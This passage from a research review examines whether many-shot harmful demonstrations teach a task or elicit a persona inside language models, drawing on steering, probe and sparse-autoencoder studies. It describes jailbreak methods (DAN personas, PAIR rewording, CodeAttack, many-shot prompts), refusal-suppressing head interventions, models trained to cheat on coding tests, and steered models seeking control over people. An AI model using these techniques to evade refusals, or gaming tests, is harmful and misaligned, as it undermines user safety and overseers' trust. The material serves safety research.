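The comparison is less direct than the table suggests, because the +0.28 figure comes from falsehoods about historical atrocities and the character figures come from outdated beliefs. The emergently misaligned model also defended ordinary factual errors at high rates, so the challenge partly measures a general tendency to defend claims. But the model defended misaligned falsehoods more often than plain truths (56% against 35%), which that tendency alone wouldn't explain. The probe may also respond to how plausible or coherent a statement sounds.

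In-context facts had a small selective effect on the probe's scores. Taking on a character lowered the scores of all kinds of statement, but the drop was smaller for errors the character would have believed than for errors the character would have rejected. In Llama, much of this effect had little to do with the particular character, since facts from other people's biographies produced about three-quarters of it. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right person worked.

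Harmful demonstrations presumably also produce a performance, because examples and prompts had shallow effects in these experiments, but nobody has checked this. Sturgeon and colleagues gave models biographical facts in the prompt and bad advice in training, but never bad advice in the prompt.

### When a learned behaviour stays narrow

If prompting mostly selects a role the model can step out of, behaviour learned in that role might stay confined to it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found something like this in fine-tuning in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained two small models on four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tests, each under 15 different system prompts, and measured how much more often the behaviour appeared under the prompt used in training than under other prompts.

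Before training, they also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its default persona. The greater the distance, the more the trained behaviour stayed confined to the prompt used in training, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B. Their explanation is that the default persona influences behaviour in every context, so changes to it spread everywhere, while training in a distant role mostly changes that role.

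They also tested this by training a model to answer under a playful-mentor prompt as it would by default, which brought that role closer to the default persona. When the model then learned to cheat on coding tests under the same prompt, it cheated about equally often under every prompt. Without the first step, it cheated 18.5 percentage points more often under the mentor prompt than under other prompts.

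If the same logic applied to examples in a prompt, harmful demonstrations would be more worrying than facts about Hitler, because an ordinary assistant misbehaving in its ordinary setting is closer to the model's default than Hitler is. But Zhao and colleagues tested only fine-tuning under fixed system prompts, and they leave open whether the pattern holds when a conversation or a document sets the context.

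## What is measured inside the model

Whether harmful demonstrations teach a task or bring out a persona, they should leave traces in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. Researchers can record the activations and see which patterns accompany which behaviour, or change them and see whether the behaviour changes.

Recording a model's internal activity gives only correlations. A pattern that appears whenever a model complies may cause the compliance, result from it, or reflect the harmful text the model has just read. Intervening on the pattern gives better evidence, but it may show only that the pattern can make a model misbehave, not that a particular prompt works through it.

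### Finding a feature for a character

The activations at one layer form a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reproduce this list accurately by combining only a few entries from a very large dictionary of directions. A contract in French might activate an entry for French and another for legal language, and leave nearly all the others at zero. Researchers call each entry a feature and work out its meaning by reading the texts that activate it most.

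Wang and colleagues built a dictionary of 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text. For each feature, they measured how much its activity on 44 test prompts rose from GPT-4o to copies that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases.

So far they had only correlations. To find the features that affect behaviour, they added each candidate in turn to the activations of the original GPT-4o. They identified ten features that made its answers misaligned while leaving at least 90% of them coherent, and that reduced misalignment when subtracted from the activations of the fine-tuned copies.

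The most powerful of the ten features on the final list had only the tenth-largest rise in activity, and none of the nine features with larger rises made the list. So the size of a change inside the model was a poor guide to its importance, even though the study's correlations were roughly in the right direction.

Wang and colleagues named the most powerful feature the "toxic persona" feature. In pre-training text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In real chat logs, it is active on jailbreak prompts and on passages that users had flagged as offensive. When the feature was turned up, GPT-4o answered in the style of a comically evil character, and when a user offered it one wish, its answer was unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the feature from the misaligned copies suppressed their misalignment.

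The name "toxic persona" goes slightly beyond the evidence, since a feature for abusive or menacing language would also be active on villains' speech and might also produce villainous answers. Turning up this feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it less accurate, whereas turning up a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. This counts against the toxic persona being a feature for bad behaviour in general, so different features control different sets of faults. The result fits a model with several bad characters only slightly better than one with several bad styles.

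### Which jailbreak prompts activate it

Wang and colleagues also checked how the feature responds to jailbreaks. They used 15,000 harmless instructions and 15,000 prompts from a public collection of jailbreaks found in the wild. Another model identified the "persona jailbreaks", meaning prompts that tell the model to adopt a transgressive persona and describe that persona in detail.

The feature's peak activity is higher on a randomly chosen persona jailbreak than on a randomly chosen jailbreak of another kind about 93% of the time. It is higher than on a randomly chosen harmless instruction 96% of the time.

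This is a correlation, and menacing language could explain part of it. A prompt that describes a lawless character in detail probably contains more menacing language than one that disguises a request as historical research. Comparing descriptions of harmless characters with menacing text that has no character in it would separate the effect of the character from the effect of the language.

Wang and colleagues also report no separate result for many-shot jailbreaks. If their collection included any, the sorting rule would have put them among the other jailbreaks, because a series of harmful dialogues doesn't assign the model a character. We therefore don't know whether showing the model a hundred harmful answers activates the feature, as describing a bad character does.

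If harmful demonstrations did not activate the toxic persona feature, that would be evidence only against the idea that they bring out a malicious character. A compliant character who helps with anything has no obvious reason to activate a feature for toxic speech.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* comes closer, because its method applies to examples in a prompt. The researchers recorded the model's activations under a system prompt asking for an evil character and subtracted those under one asking for a kind character. The difference is a direction for "evil", and they can score any later prompt by how far its activations lie along it. Marks and colleagues report that examples of a trait in the prompt push activations along such directions.

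This is the most direct internal support for the persona reading of demonstrations, but it comes only from recorded activations. A prompt full of cruel answers may move the activations towards "evil" because the model is reading cruel text, whether or not it is about to write that way. A better comparison would present the same text as quoted documents, a format that had almost no effect on Gemini's behaviour. If the score rose equally in both cases, it would be measuring what the model had read.

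### Steering open models with one feature

Most studies that intervene on persona features use fine-tuned models. The most thorough, by Vetter and colleagues (August 2026), fine-tuned four open models on harmful advice and separate copies of the same models on sound advice in the same fields. Comparing the two sets of models cancels out changes that come from, for example, training on a lot of medical text.

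Harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal, safety guidance and the assistant's own identity. The team picked about 30 promising features in each model and added them one at a time to a copy that had learned only sound advice. The table gives the highest rates of misaligned answers, counting only settings in which at most 10% of the answers were incoherent.

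| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Best single feature (%) | Worst result of fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1 | 35.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6 | 22.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.2 | 24.6 |

In three of the four models, turning up a single feature increased harmful behavior more than fine-tuning on thousands of examples of bad advice did. The 62% result came from a feature that activates when someone tries to put an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. When this feature was turned up, Gemma 3 described itself as a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, sometimes with a disclaimer that they were hypothetical.

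A control experiment strengthens the result. The team steered each model with 50 features drawn at random from those that had changed most during fine-tuning. These produced almost no misalignment, averaging 0.06% in Gemma 2 and Llama and 0.20% in Qwen, while the chosen features averaged 4.6% in Gemma 2, 2.2% in Llama and 3.3% in Qwen. Most of the chosen features still did nothing, as their low averages show, and four in five of all the candidates failed.

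Misalignment also took different forms, which one shared evil persona would not explain. In response to the same question, one feature in Gemma 2 produced a megalomaniac, another a moraliser about the sexes, and a third a rabble-rouser.

Conversely, turning down the megalomania feature cut Gemma 2's misalignment after fine-tuning to about 1%. In Llama, fine-tuning had weakened a feature for the assistant's statements about its own role, and turning that feature up cut misalignment after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%. The Llama result may be the more interesting one for the persona reading, because it suggests that fine-tuning does some of its damage by weakening the default Assistant persona, and not only by bringing out a worse one.

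The features that best caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably reverse it. Apparently, a feature can produce bad behaviour even if fine-tuning did not act through that feature. The same distinction would apply to harmful demonstrations, but nobody has shown that a feature can produce the behaviour they elicit or that they act through one.

To find out what kind of text these features come from, Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the harmful features. The top documents contained villains from fiction and role-play, accounts of coercion and domination, and sarcastic opinion pieces on politics and morals. This part of the study is correlational. The documents came from an open collection used as a substitute for the models' undisclosed training data, and a document that activates a feature did not necessarily teach the model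 that feature.

### Function vectors

The best intervention evidence for the task reading comes from work on harmless word puzzles. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models lists of paired words, such as countries with their capitals or words with their opposites, and searched for the parts of the network that represent the task.

The researchers focused on attention heads, which gather information from earlier text. First they recorded each head's average output on prompts whose examples had correct answers. Then they shuffled the answers, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and ran the model again with one head's output replaced by its recorded average. The head's effect is the resulting change in the probability of the right answer, so a rise from 10% to 25% is an effect of 0.15.

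In GPT-J, an early open model with 6 billion parameters, researchers chose the ten attention heads with the largest average effects across many tasks. They added up those heads' average outputs for one task to get what is called a function vector. They then inserted this vector about a third of the way through the network while the model read a word with no examples.

Adding one vector per task raised accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. The tests used only words that the model got right with ten examples in the prompt, so the vectors recovered more than half of what the examples achieve in GPT-J and over four-fifths in Llama 2 70B. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J had to complete a sentence about what a word means, it gave the word's opposite 55% of the time with the vector for opposites and 1.5% of the time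 without it.

If harmful demonstrations teach a task, there should be a corresponding compact vector that makes the model answer a harmful request without demonstrations and leaves its answers to other questions unchanged. No published study seems to have looked for one.

Finding a function vector for harmful demonstrations would not by itself show that the model had learned a task. The method, like the steering directions of Bigelow and colleagues, captures whatever the examples have in common, and that could be a character. It would be more informative to add the vector and test how the model behaves on unrelated questions. Even harmless function vectors sometimes have effects beyond the task in their examples. Todd and colleagues took an English–French vector from single-word translations, and adding it sometimes made the model translate the whole sentence.

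The task vectors mentioned in the first section come from 2023 work by Hendel and colleagues, who argued that such a vector does not depend on the final question. Dai and Patel describe 2024 work by Halawi and colleagues on false or harmful demonstrations, in which the influence of these demonstrations appears in the network's later layers. This influence is associated with what Halawi and colleagues call false induction heads. An ordinary induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came after it, while a false one copies misleading material.

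Late copying would fit the task reading. It implies that a model computes a sound answer in its early and middle layers and that the examples override it near the end, which looks more like imitation than a change of persona. However, a superficial persona could look the same, and the personas built from examples seemed to be superficial.

### The drift of a harmful question

Chen and colleagues, whose account of many-shot jailbreaking as implicit fine-tuning appeared earlier, made the only measurement in this section taken directly on many-shot prompts. They put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before the same harmful question and recorded the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the last token.

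Principal component analysis of separate harmful and harmless prompts, with no demonstrations, identified the two directions along which the model's internal states vary most. Plotted along these directions, harmful and harmless prompts fall in different regions. With one demonstration, the fixed question fell among the harmful prompts, and the model refused it. With 16, prompts containing it formed a separate cluster on the harmless side. Prompts with 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations lay between, in order of the number of demonstrations.

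Chen and colleagues describe the movement as nearly linear and call it the core signature of the attack. Both descriptions are a little strong. The five groups lie in the right order, which shows that the shift is gradual but not that each example adds an equal amount. All the demonstrations were harmful, so the map can't show how much of the shift would follow from any run of answered questions, harmful or not. The researchers also only recorded the model's internal state, and didn't shift the question's representation back to see whether the model would refuse again.

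The map also has no axis for character, because Chen and colleagues fitted it to harmful and harmless requests. A model that had taken on a villain's character, one that had learned to answer everything, and one that no longer represented the question as dangerous could all appear in the same place on the map.

### A lost harm signal or a lost refusal

Chen and colleagues' map can't separate whether the model represents a prompt as harmful from whether it refuses the prompt. The two usually occur together, and both are true of the harmful prompts that define one side of the map. Earlier work had found a direction for harmfulness at the last token of the user's request and a different one for refusal at the tokens that follow it. Building on that work, *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extracted both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then recorded how three kinds of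 successful jailbreak scored on each in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Jailbreak | What it does | Harmfulness signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Gives the model an unrestricted persona | Present | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Rewords the request | Suppressed | Present |
| CodeAttack | Hides the request in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Only the persona jailbreak leaves the model's signal for harmful requests intact, but the signal that normally leads to a refusal is missing. For DAN and PAIR, both signals came back strongly once the model had begun writing its harmful answer, apparently too late to stop it.

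Many-shot prompts were not among the three. If they produce the DAN pattern, the model's activations register that the request is harmful, and the model answers anyway. That would rule out the idea that a long run of demonstrations merely confuses the model about what it is reading. It would not help decide whether the demonstrations teach a task or bring out a compliant persona, because a model following a learned rule such as "answer even harmful requests" would also have to recognise the harm and go ahead.

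Chen and colleagues took their measurements at the last token of the prompt, which is roughly where Chua and colleagues look for refusal, so the drift may be mostly a fading refusal signal. The plot alone can't confirm this.

Earlier studies disagree about how much jailbreaks weaken the harm signal. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that effective jailbreaks noticeably weaken the harmfulness feature in most of the models it covered. It also found that steering with a direction taken from one type of jailbreak prevented other types from succeeding, which suggests that different jailbreaks share some internal mechanisms.

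*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) found that the model's internal signal of harmfulness largely persists under attack. The study traced the refusal direction back to the attention heads that contribute to it, and compared those heads on harmless prompts, refused harmful prompts, and successful jailbreaks. In the successful jailbreaks, one group of heads, mostly in the earliest layers, became much less active, while another group, in the middle layers, stayed active or became more so.

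Yin and colleagues then intervened on the first group of heads. Pushing the outputs of eight of these heads against the refusal direction made Llama 3 8B comply with 95% of harmful requests it had previously refused, and Llama 2 7B with 82%. The same push on randomly chosen heads reached 4% and 10%. This suggests that refusal is easy to switch off at these heads, but they caution that real attacks may also work in other ways. Because the intervention pushes directly against refusal, any effect it had was almost bound to be a reduction in refusal.

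Their attacks included many-shot prompts, pooled with other methods. Of about 10,000 attempts, only 176 succeeded on Llama 3 8B and 378 on Llama 2 7B, and the main results don't list the many-shot successes separately. The conflict with the 2024 study may come partly from definitions. Yin and colleagues treat activity along the refusal direction as the sign that the model has detected harm, but Chua and colleagues show that refusal and harmfulness can occur separately.

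Chua and colleagues also trained models so that the two signals rise together, which cut the average success rate of the attacks they tested by a factor of about 4.7 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The training also included plain examples of refusals, so linking the signals may not account for all of the improvement.

### A direction that failed the causal test

Liu and colleagues made the one attempt to both record and intervene on a model's internal activity when the prompt contains bad advice, and the result was negative. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, looking for what happens inside the model when harmful text comes with a request to continue it.

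The experiment used four kinds of prompt, containing harmful or sensible text with or without a request to continue it. The measure was the change in activations when the request was added to harmful text, minus the change when it was added to sensible text. This should remove the separate effects of harmful text and of the request, leaving the effect of combining them.

The direction correlated strongly with the experimental condition. Liu and colleagues fitted it on financial advice and half of the test questions, and it separated the conditions on the other half. It did equally well on advice about extreme sports, which they had not used for fitting. It separated the conditions better than all 100 random directions they tested, and it was nearly unrelated to the direction for harmful content.

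They then steered the model with this direction on financial prompts that asked it to follow the harmful style. If the direction caused the misalignment, subtracting it should have improved the answers and adding it should have worsened them.

| Intervention on the activations | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 20.3 |
| Subtract the direction, weakest setting | 12.5 |
| Subtract the direction, middle setting | 12.5 |
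| Subtract the direction, strongest setting | 18.8 |
| Add the direction | 9.4 |
| Control: random directions | 6 to 22 |
| Control: direction for harmful content | 6.2 |
| Control: direction for style | 18.8 |

Subtracting the direction helped a little at first and then stopped helping. Adding it made the answers better. Random directions had about as much effect, and the direction for harmful content had more. Liu and colleagues withdrew any causal claim and describe the original direction as a correlate.

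The percentages are consistent with 64 answers per setting, which would make the drop from 20.3% to 12.5% a difference of five answers. A sample that small could easily miss a small real effect. The test also covered only one direction, at one layer of one model. A character could be spread over several directions, as the variety of features in Vetter and colleagues' study would suggest, and then pushing along any one of them would not change it.

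The result is still a reason to be cautious about the other recordings. This direction generalised to a new subject and beat every random control, which would normally look like strong evidence, but it had no detectable effect on behaviour. The drift that Chen and colleagues plotted has passed fewer checks than this direction did.

### Explaining the spread without personas

Some researchers doubt that personas are needed to explain even the fine-tuned models. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that misalignment spreads to new prompts the way any learned behaviour does, more strongly the more closely they resemble the training data.

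One study measured how closely questions resembled the harmful training data, using activations from the original models before any harmful training. For each of 822 questions from a public chatbot site, it took the activations at the last token and measured their distance from the average activations on the training data. The models were then fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code, and another model rated how evil their answers were. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, questions further from the training data got less evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The original models showed almost no such trend (−0.07).

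The correlation somewhat overstates the support for the theory. It comes from the layer that gave the best correlation in each case, and the analysis averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the variation between individual questions. The direction of the effect is still consistent, and it held at many layers.

Two further results are hard to explain with a single evil persona. When Li and colleagues rewrote the training data from advice into computer code, or the other way round, without changing its content, misalignment fell by about half on average. The directions they extracted from different misaligned models also did not always match. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the direction from medical advice was very similar to the one from financial advice (a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical) but unrelated to the one from insecure code (−0.04).

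Olmo fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut this rate to 1.3%, while removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. If both datasets had brought out the same character, removing either direction should have lowered the rate.

The comparison relevant to demonstrations is less convincing. Li and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models given an evil system prompt, and with models given eight evil answers in their prompt. The table shows the correlation between distance and evilness for each.

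| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Evil system prompt | Eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | about 0 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |
| Average evilness (0 to 100) | 27.7 | 49.9 | 17.5 |

The paper concludes from the missing trend in the last two columns that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. But it measures distance from the insecure code, and the eight examples were evil answers to general questions, with no code. There is little reason for their influence to fade as questions get further from the code. Measuring distance from the examples themselves would have been a fair test of whether prompting has more effect on questions that resemble the examples. Some models also show strong trends under prompting, but the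 averages hide them because their directions differ between models.

Resemblance between the demonstrations and the question could explain the topic-mismatch result with Claude 2.0. It explains Gemini's behaviour poorly, because demonstrations of reckless financial advice affected its answers to unrelated questions nearly as much as its answers to related ones.

A last experiment is hard for either account to explain. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of each of eight standard questions in 200 different ways, without changing the meaning. The evilness of the fine-tuned models' answers varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Distance did not predict these swings. A stable character would probably not come and go with a few random tokens either, unless the model is so evenly balanced between two characters that almost any change can switch it from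 one to the other.

### What a claim about a persona needs

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the general objection to explanations of this kind. They review research that describes AI failures in human terms, such as deception, scheming and emergent misalignment, and argue that the conclusions often go further than the evidence supports. They ask that the evidence match the claim, but do not reject the human terms. On their view, a claim about the internal cause of a model's behavior needs a different kind of support from a claim about the behavior itself.

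By that standard, experiments like Liu and colleagues' support well the claim that harmful demonstrations make the tested model give reckless advice. The claim that they do so by bringing out a reckless persona is about cause, and the same answers could come from following an ambiguous instruction, continuing a story, a habit that training had rewarded, or a goal of the model's own. Gupta and colleagues list all of these as ways to produce one surface behaviour. The claim that demonstrations teach a task also needs evidence about cause, and for harmful requests it currently has no more than the persona claim does.

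Results from probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations, need particular caution. A probe for deception may respond to villainous characters, role-play, negative sentiment or high-stakes vocabulary, because these tend to occur together with deception in the data. Many-shot prompts contain many of the same features, so a rise in a persona score on such a prompt would need to be compared with the score on equally unpleasant text that has no character in it.

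The behavioural measurements that these internal studies rely on also vary with the scoring method. Gupta and colleagues rescored one fixed set of answers from fine-tuned models using different judge models and slightly different cut-off rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two harmless but peculiar datasets, one of unpopular aesthetic preferences and one with toilet themes. Judges rated 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers as misaligned, respectively, so a few points of misalignment may mean only that unusual training has disrupted the model's usual behavior. Vetter and colleagues' 62% is far above this level, but some of the weaker steering results in their study are not. Prompting experiments would need their own baseline. The nearest equivalent is Liu and colleagues' test with sensible documents, which produced no misaligned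 answers.
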